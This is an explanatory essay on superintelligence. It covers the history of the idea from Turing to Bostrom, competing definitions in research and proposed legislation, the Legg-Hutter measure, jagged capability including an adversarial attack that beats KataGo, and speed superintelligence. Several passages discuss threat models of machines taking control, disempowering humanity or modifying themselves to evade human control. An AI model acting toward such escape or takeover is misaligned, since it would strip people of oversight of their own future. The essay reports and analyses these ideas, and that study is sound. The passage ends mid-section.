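# Superintelligence after general AI: speed, quality and human irrelevance

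## General intelligence in machines and the idea of surpassing it

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. An enhanced human brain or a very well organised group of people could in principle have it, but nearly everyone who uses the word today means an artificial system. Many of them expect that system to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. For some sixty years, mainly mathematicians and philosophers discussed the idea, but by 2025 some of the largest AI companies had made superintelligence a stated goal.

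### The working vocabulary

Narrow AI does one kind of task. A chess program can beat every living player but cannot write a letter or read a bus timetable. General AI, or AGI, would be one system that could do all of these and also learn an unfamiliar job, such as keeping a small firm's accounts, about as well as an ordinary person. There is no exact threshold for general AI. In the essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman (2025), chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and roughly defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He did not specify how many fields or which humans.

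A model, such as GPT-4, is a trained neural network, in practice a very large file of numbers. An agent is a model that can act. The software around it supplies a goal and tools, and the model works through many steps, checking results and trying again, without a person typing each instruction. Altman's example is a software-engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. He expected it to need a lot of supervision and to be surprisingly bad at some things.

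An instance is one running copy of a model. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers will hold. Altman goes on to ask the reader to picture a thousand such agents, or a million. Going from one to a million takes more hardware but no further training. By contrast, a firm that wants a thousand more human engineers has to find a thousand people, each of whom took more than twenty years to raise and educate.

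Effective compute is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even though the hardware is unchanged. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for more computation per dollar, 2.5 for rising spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth. In principle, that would be enough to run ten billion instances for every one running today. They warn that multiplying the factors also multiplies their uncertainties. How much the extra compute would improve the systems' abilities is a separate question.

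### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect the machines to take control. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article sceptical of alarm about AI, quotes Turing's view that the prospect was "remote" though "not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

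The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for surpassing human intelligence and a much shorter timetable. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

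Good called the machine the last invention humans need make only on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this condition, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Good himself repeated the phrase about the last invention without the condition in a later passage, where he judged it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also held that human survival depended on building the machine early, while many of his successors came to fear nearly the opposite.

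Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything. It explains how such a machine might pull further ahead, but not how a system only as capable as a typical person would reach that starting point. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction author, stated the missing step in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. A good deal of later argument depends on this claim, which the essay makes in a single parenthetical sentence.

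Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. The physicist Stan Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word for accelerating technical progress in general, but Vinge tied it to superhuman minds. He listed four ways they might come about: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. His essay is much darker than Good's paper. Vinge wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also didn't expect anyone to hold back, because the economic and military advantage of each advance was so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there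 first.

Vinge was careful about timing, partly because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. In his abstract, Vinge predicted the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in the text he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might fall short of the brain by up to ten orders of magnitude, and its progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. Progress did not level off, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. This weakens one of Vinge's reasons for doubt, though cheap hardware alone is still far from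 a machine with a mind.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as, roughly, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He tried to estimate when it would arrive by comparing the processing power of brains and computers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, and signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second. Allowing five bits per signal, Bostrom calculated that the brain performs on the order of 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina, whose function programmers knew how to imitate. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. With speeds doubling every twelve to eighteen months, machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between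 about 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and expected superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

Bostrom could calculate the hardware requirements, but not the software. For the software, he looked to networks that learn as a child does. He judged that backpropagation, then the usual way of training artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train leading models that are many orders of magnitude larger. The broad direction of his forecast has proved more accurate than his account of how it would happen, which is a reason for some caution about any detailed prediction of what comes next. Of the dated forecasts, Good's has failed, Vinge's range has four years left, and Bostrom's has about seven.

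Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, shifted the emphasis from when machines would surpass humans to what would happen afterward. The book's central comparison is with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. Human fate would similarly depend on what a superintelligent machine did. Humans' one advantage would be moving first, so the practical problem is how to set the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion in a way that lets people survive it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, as Miles Brundage recounts in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, and Bostrom told an interviewer that its ideas were gaining traction at major technology companies. Many people remained unconvinced, and *Mocking AI Panic* made the complaint, reasonable in 2015, that pundits had usually overstated how far AI had come since Turing's day.

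### A stated company goal

In December 2024 Altman was still talking mainly about AGI. He guessed that it would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", and that there would be a long stretch between it and superintelligence. In January 2025 TIME reported on a new post in which Altman said that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In December, OpenAI's anniversary essay *Ten years* (2025) stated Altman's belief that in ten more years the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence".

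Other companies use "superintelligence" in their names. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a startup whose only purpose is to build safe superintelligence, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs the following year. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more cautious. They call human-level AGI a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, and treat the path from there to superintelligence as a set of open research questions.

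OpenAI's 2026 statements are harder to interpret. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and presents a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way. Euronews (2026) took the document as a sign that OpenAI now cared less about AGI than before and more about getting its products to the public. The article also spells out AGI as "artificial general superintelligence", which shows how easily the two ideas are confused. OpenAI's wording seems to have changed more than its aim. Zhao Ying, writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn (2026), reported on a later statement in which Altman and OpenAI's research chief, Jakub Pachocki, listed as goals an automated AI researcher, faster economic progress and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. An automated AI researcher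 is very nearly the machine that Good's argument depends on. Zhao also noted that the statement followed OpenAI's announcement that it would sell shares to the public. A company planning to do so has reason to sound both ambitious and responsible.

In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and in the same passage proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also said, more strongly, that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future, as quoted in Hamza Faisal's *OpenAI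 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary named after OpenAI's own piece, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh, because OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Still, by Faisal's account the limits could loosen as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow, and such limits constrain a developer only if someone else decides when to loosen them. These statements are good evidence of what the companies intend, but a chief executive who is raising money is a less reliable source on whether they can do it.

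### What AI can do in December 2026

In February 2025, Altman asked readers to imagine an agent that could work on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. Agents have since gone well past that. Genewein and colleagues' examples from 2026 include the translation of Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. They also include an autonomous search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws and drafted the repairs. AI systems have also proved famous open problems in mathematics. Much of this frontier work was very expensive to run, but ordinary use is already widespread. In mid-2025, Altman said that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. How close such systems are to superintelligence depends on how it is defined, and even the people trying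 to build it disagree about that. Whether general AI would lead to superintelligence, and what would become of humans if it did, are separate questions.

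## What counts as superintelligence

Defining superintelligence as far exceeding human performance in virtually all cognitive domains leaves open how many domains count, how large the margin must be, and which humans the system must outperform. People in the same argument often answer these questions differently, so a system that one person would call superintelligent may fall well short of another's definition.

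### Six definitions side by side

Philosophers usually start from Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines superintelligence as an intellect that outperforms humans by a wide margin in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Many AI researchers instead use a grid from Google DeepMind, published in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The grid has five levels of performance. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The grid also separates narrow systems from general ones, and only a general system at the superhuman level counts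 as "artificial superintelligence".

Campaigners and lawmakers have written definitions too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley had introduced in the U.S. Congress a month earlier, would set up a federal testing programme. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarised an outright ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, gives the most demanding of the six definitions.

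| Definition | How many domains | By what margin | Compared with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all "of interest" | Greatly | "Humans" |
| Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Any | Every human |
| Future of Life Institute | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | "All humans" |
| Hawley's bill | Most domains or tasks | None: matching is enough | Humans, unspecified |
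| Sanders and Casar | A broad range of domains or tasks | None: matching is enough | Humans, unspecified |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

The last column is the hardest to interpret, because "humans" can mean a typical person, the best person in each field, or everyone working together. Bostrom's earlier wording, which *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes, was clearer. It specified "the best human brains" and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. His 2014 book also has a much higher category, "strong superintelligence", for a system vastly beyond the combined intellectual ability of present humanity. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "all humans" could mean each human or all of them at once. Nolan (2025),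 reporting for Fortune in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, took it to mean exceeding the intelligence "of all of humanity". These standards are very different, since a program that could outdo any single biologist might still do worse than a laboratory of five hundred.

Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with a group of experts rather than one person, because a single AI system may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. That is at least a hundred thousand years of expert labour, roughly the output of an entire specialised research field, and the system should finish in about one year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay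 that argues against building such systems, similarly requires feats that no collection of humans could perform.

The two bills are at the other extreme. Sanders wrote of banning "an artificial mind smarter than any human", as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But according to its summary, the bill covers any system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", human-level performance over a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, the ban as summarised would plausibly cover a product already released, with prison terms of up to twenty years for violations. A low bar may be justified, because a ban that applied only to systems able to outthink everyone might come too late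 to enforce, but it would be more candid to call it a ban on AGI.

Sanders and Casar also offer an alternative to counting domains, testing whether the system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under Hawley's bill, a human-level system counts only if it can also work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings and, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, modify itself in ways that could get around human control. The bill uses the term mainly to tell the Department of Energy what to look for, so a loose definition does less harm there than in a criminal statute.

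### A mathematical measure of general intelligence

Genewein and colleagues don't give exact thresholds, because they treat intelligence as a continuum. For this they draw on a formula that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It scores an agent by the reward it would earn across every task that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

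Here π is the agent, meaning a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. Each μ is an environment, which consists of a world that responds to the agent's actions and a rule for handing out reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

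The sum gives higher scores to broadly capable agents. An agent that earns full reward in a single environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, and no reward in any other, scores 2^(−1000), which is practically zero. A mediocre agent that earns a little reward in a great many simple environments scores far higher.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the same weights as in the formula. After each observation it updates those weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the remaining hypotheses. The Legg-Hutter score is an expected reward over the same weighted collection, so AIXI maximises it by construction. Other agents can still do better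 in particular environments. A program built for chess, for example, would beat AIXI in early games, while AIXI was still working out the rules.

Nobody can compute either the score or AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires proving that a program for μ is the shortest one. Some shorter candidates keep running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs eventually stop. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter programs for μ without establishing that the latest one is the shortest. AIXI needs weights based on K(μ) for infinitely many environments. Computable programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the simple versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for modest gains.

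The formula is useful mainly because it defines "more generally intelligent" precisely without reference to human beings. It doesn't set a boundary between AGI and superintelligence, and nobody has worked out a person's score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Mathematicians often treat this dependence as unimportant in the limit, but it may matter in practice. Critics can also fairly ask why performance averaged over all computable worlds should matter to people who live in one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the sum to tasks of present and future human interest, but someone would then have to decide which tasks those are, as with the ordinary definitions.

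### Hard cases

A chess engine is the easiest of the hard cases. Morris and colleagues class Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than leading scientists can. Such programs cover far too few domains to count as superintelligence under any of the six definitions. Experts can disagree about a program's level even within a single game. Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, only at the 99th percentile, while Genewein and colleagues describe it as superhuman.

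Large companies are harder to classify. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no individual could do, and it looks superintelligent compared with any one person over a wide range of work. But companies are worse than their own best employees at some things, such as playing chess or writing a novel. Morris and colleagues exclude companies by classing systems that have people in the loop as non-AI, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do small online tasks. Genewein and colleagues instead require a superintelligence to outperform large organisations. That seems better, because thousands of organisations can already outthink any one person, and most people would not call an AI system superintelligent if it only equalled a good one.

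If the humans being compared with a system can use AI tools, the bar for superintelligence rises as the tools improve. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence, let it do the task and take credit for the result, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by limiting the humans to 2010 technology. The year is arbitrary, but some cutoff is necessary. A modern baseline makes more sense for other purposes. Morris and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has today's safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Genewein and colleagues also mention a stricter "human obsolescence" definition, under which adding a large group of people to the system would no longer improve its results.

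Definitions differ on how to classify a system that works at the level of a good specialist in everything, from cardiology to contract law to Hungarian poetry, but never above it. No person has ever had that range. Morris and colleagues would call the system "expert AGI", two levels below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place it between their own notions of AGI and superintelligence, but allow that it is arguably a form of superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* would call it full AGI, and it would be illegal under the wording of the Sanders-Casar summary. Whether it meets Bostrom's 2014 definition is unclear, because it would outperform any one person in nearly every domain but would not outperform the best person in any of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a somewhat stronger system, "smarter than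 a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". His comparison is with the best people, but it covers most fields rather than virtually all.

Today's models are far beyond human level at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and they expect that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. But they judge that current models are not yet general enough, and list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as clear practical limitations. Today's models are not superintelligent by their standard or by Bostrom's, but they may be by the standard of the Sanders-Casar bill.

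### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics think trying to define superintelligence is confused. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is poor at many other things. Kelly also argues that because engineers face trade-offs, a mind designed to do everything will be worse at each task than one built for it. Machines collectively surpass human bodies in speed, strength and precision, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

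The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that anyone waiting for a machine that is human-like in every respect may be caught off guard by "savant systems", which surpass people in some respects but remain deficient in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this idea and call this sort of mind "strange intelligence". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that any way of combining all the possible goals and environments into one number would be arbitrary. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

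The complaint about arbitrary numbers is right, as one recent index shows. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten scores, for abilities such as planning, memory and autonomy, into a weighted geometric mean, which penalises lopsided systems. Suppose that the weights are equal, that one system scores 1.0 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth, and that another scores 0.8 on all ten. Their geometric means are about 0.79 and 0.80, so the even system ranks slightly higher. With an ordinary average, the scores are 0.91 and 0.80, and the lopsided system ranks well ahead. Both calculations are valid, and no fact about intelligence determines which to use.

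A system that is better than another on every dimension is ahead however the dimensions are weighted, so Kelly's stronger claim, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, does not follow. The definitions of Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues come close to this standard, because they require superiority in nearly every domain and don't combine the domains into a total score. Weights are needed only to interpret the word "virtually", because someone has to decide which exceptions are minor.

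The prediction based on trade-offs has not held up very well so far. General-purpose models now do frontier work in both mathematics and programming. A general system can also use specialised tools, such as a chess engine, without having to outperform them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict more modestly that people will probably remain better in some areas as long as human and machine minds are built differently. That is plausible, though those areas might be few or unimportant.

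In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single scale and that more computing power may not always produce more of it. But animal intelligence isn't a single scale either, and humans still left chimpanzees far behind. The same could happen between AI and humans. People decide whether a forest stands, for example, even though squirrels are better at remembering acorns. The comparison with animals is a good reply to the claim that many dimensions rule out a decisive gap, but it does not show that AI will open one.

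The objection is stronger against arguments that treat intelligence as a quantity that feeds its own growth. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, argues that Bostrom switches between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A machine that is better than people at most tasks will be better at designing AI, but the conclusion that its intelligence then grows exponentially requires a single variable that can grow. A commenter on the essay called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve on several variables at once. That is a fair answer, though having several variables makes the speed of any such process much harder to calculate.

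### Jagged capability

Researchers now call abilities "jagged" when they are superhuman on some tasks and below human level on others. Jaggedness can occur even within a single skill. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was not good at ordinary Go. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, and KataGo did not respond until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Researchers then tried to fix the weakness, partly by training KataGo on such attacks. By 2024 some defences could stop the known attacks, but newly trained attackers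 could still beat them.

For years, people had with good reason called these Go programs superhuman, because they were superhuman against opponents who played normally. Most definitions of superintelligence don't specify whether a system has to be better than humans only on average or also in the worst case, though Genewein and colleagues do say "reliably". The distinction matters more where someone is looking for weaknesses, as in computer security or war.

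Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre mistake does not refute a claim that a system has general intelligence, and that a brilliant score on one test, such as an IQ test, does not support one. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can mislabel an image after changes too small for people to see. Critics such as Gary Marcus took this as a sign that the programs had learned only superficial patterns. Later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't perceive. Humans also misperceive images, but nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

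*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to cover for its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot retain what it learned yesterday may look up its old notes each time. This is adequate for many jobs, but it may fail on work that depends on months of accumulated experience.

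### Why superhuman generality is hard to measure

A test of generality needs a list of tasks, and the result is only as general as the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, warns that the party making the claim can choose the tasks. It praises the Google DeepMind levels for treating generality as a separate scale, but notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the company. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. Because no one can list every task that a general intelligence could do, they recommend a "living" test to which examiners keep adding tasks. Failing one ordinary task that people can do is enough to deny a system a level, but no number of passes can strictly prove that it has reached one. They expect the required pass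 rate to be very high but below 100 percent, and do not give a figure.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, considered it too crude to class systems simply as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that they instead proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. One level is success across most human cognitive domains. This scale is finer, but someone still has to decide what counts as a domain.

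*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a more concrete plan. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Examiners would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would do at least as well as half the sample on each one.

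Comparing a system with a representative sample of people works much better for AGI than for superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. If researchers tested two samples of a thousand people, the median would barely change between them, but the top score might change a lot. A system that is better than every human must also beat the very best people, whom a representative sample is likely to miss. The world's best mathematician, for example, would almost certainly not be in either sample.

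Testing also has practical problems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Banning tools would be unrealistic, because companies sell the model and its tools as one system and the parts may be impossible to separate. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and give the human participants the same tools, which again raises the question of the human baseline.

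Nobody will ever run the comparison that Genewein and colleagues describe, because it would mean hiring tens of thousands of experts, taking away everything invented since 2010 and waiting ten years. The nearest substitute is to look at problems that a whole field has worked on for decades without success. If an AI system solves one, the field's failure gives a rough measure of human performance to compare it with. Mathematics has supplied several such cases, but it is only one domain, and it suits this kind of comparison unusually well.

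Superhuman performance is easier to verify in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, and in chess, where the result of the game settles who played better. But the domains of interest also include diplomacy, running a company and raising a child. These have no such check, the outcome may take years to appear, and no one can replay the same situation with a human in charge. If a system gave better advice on these matters than any person could, its advice might at first look unusual or even wrong.

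## Superintelligence through speed and numbers

A system could surpass people without thinking any better than they do if it thought much faster or ran as a great many copies. Bostrom calls these speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. They are the least mysterious routes beyond general AI because anyone with a human-level system could in principle follow them by adding hardware. It is less clear how far beyond human ability hardware alone would take such a system.

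### A human mind on faster hardware

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as the original did. Milan (2024) quotes his figures in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

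The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines someone who thinks ten thousand times faster than normal watching a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours. His figure is somewhat too long, since a cup dropped from one metre lands in just under half a second, which the fast mind would experience as about an hour and a quarter. It could read a scientific paper in that time, but it could not catch the cup without an arm that moved fast enough.

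Bostrom takes such speeds seriously because computer components are much faster than nerve cells. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and light travels about 2.5 million times faster. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can't be much bigger than a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic system with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

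Neither ratio compares speeds of thought. The brain makes up for slow components by using about a hundred billion of them at once. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that the whole brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second. On that estimate, a single processor core doing one operation per cycle would need about 19 months to match one second of the brain's work. AI systems are far faster than a single core because they use huge numbers of circuits in parallel, so their speed depends on how many circuits work at once, how fast data moves between them and memory, and how many steps the method needs. A language model does billions of multiplications for every word it writes. Developers can also use faster components to run larger models, which give better answers at the same speed as before.

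The component ratio matters most for work done in a long chain of steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. Bostrom points out that anything the brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. A computer can do billions in that time, which is why machines beat people at arithmetic long before they beat them at recognising faces.

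Speed also conflicts with size. Sandberg (2018) explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that communication already runs close to the speed of light and can't get much faster. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the parts of a very fast computer have to sit close together. In Bostrom's planet-sized system, a processor would wait about twenty million cycles for a reply from the far side, so the system might behave more like a society than a single mind.

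### How fast current systems are

"Fast" can refer to the time per answer, the total output of all running copies in an hour, or the elapsed time on a whole task. Elapsed time runs from when someone hands over a job until they receive the finished work, including any waiting for tests, deliveries or other people. If a company doubles its servers, its total output can double while each answer takes as long as before.

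Developers measure a model's writing speed in tokens per second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports up to 750 tokens a second, or about 560 words, for an OpenAI model on chips from Cerebras, the company that published the article. Er puts this at eleven times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 writes roughly 50 words a second. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, gives Cerebras's own figure of more than 4,400 tokens a second for a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, on newer Cerebras hardware.

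An advanced typist writes about two words a second, so the Cerebras version of OpenAI's model writes about 280 times as fast, and Fable 5 about 25 times as fast. The gap is wider in reading. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can read several books in seconds, about what Bostrom expected of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed.

The gap is much smaller for whole tasks. OpenAI tested its models on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which a model has to operate a computer, and simulated how long each task would take. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A person might also take 40 minutes to do a job at a computer. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna has the shortest time per task, at 0.6 minutes, but only on its low-effort setting. The most capable entry is Claude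 Fable 5.2 on its maximum setting, so buyers still trade speed against quality. Words per second is a poor way to compare models with people, because much of what a capable model writes is reasoning that the user never needs, while people mostly reason silently.

Software gives a better comparison of elapsed time. The AI translation of Bun took less than two weeks. Just reading the original 500,000 lines at one line a second would take a programmer about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, and rewriting them would take far longer. But different agents can work on different parts of a program at once, so the project's speed is weak evidence of how fast any one agent thought.

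### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. For example, a typist working at 120 words a minute, with five characters a word, strikes ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister don't count how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text.

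Very different activities give similar figures. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits a second. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times more than people act on. Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained this gap.

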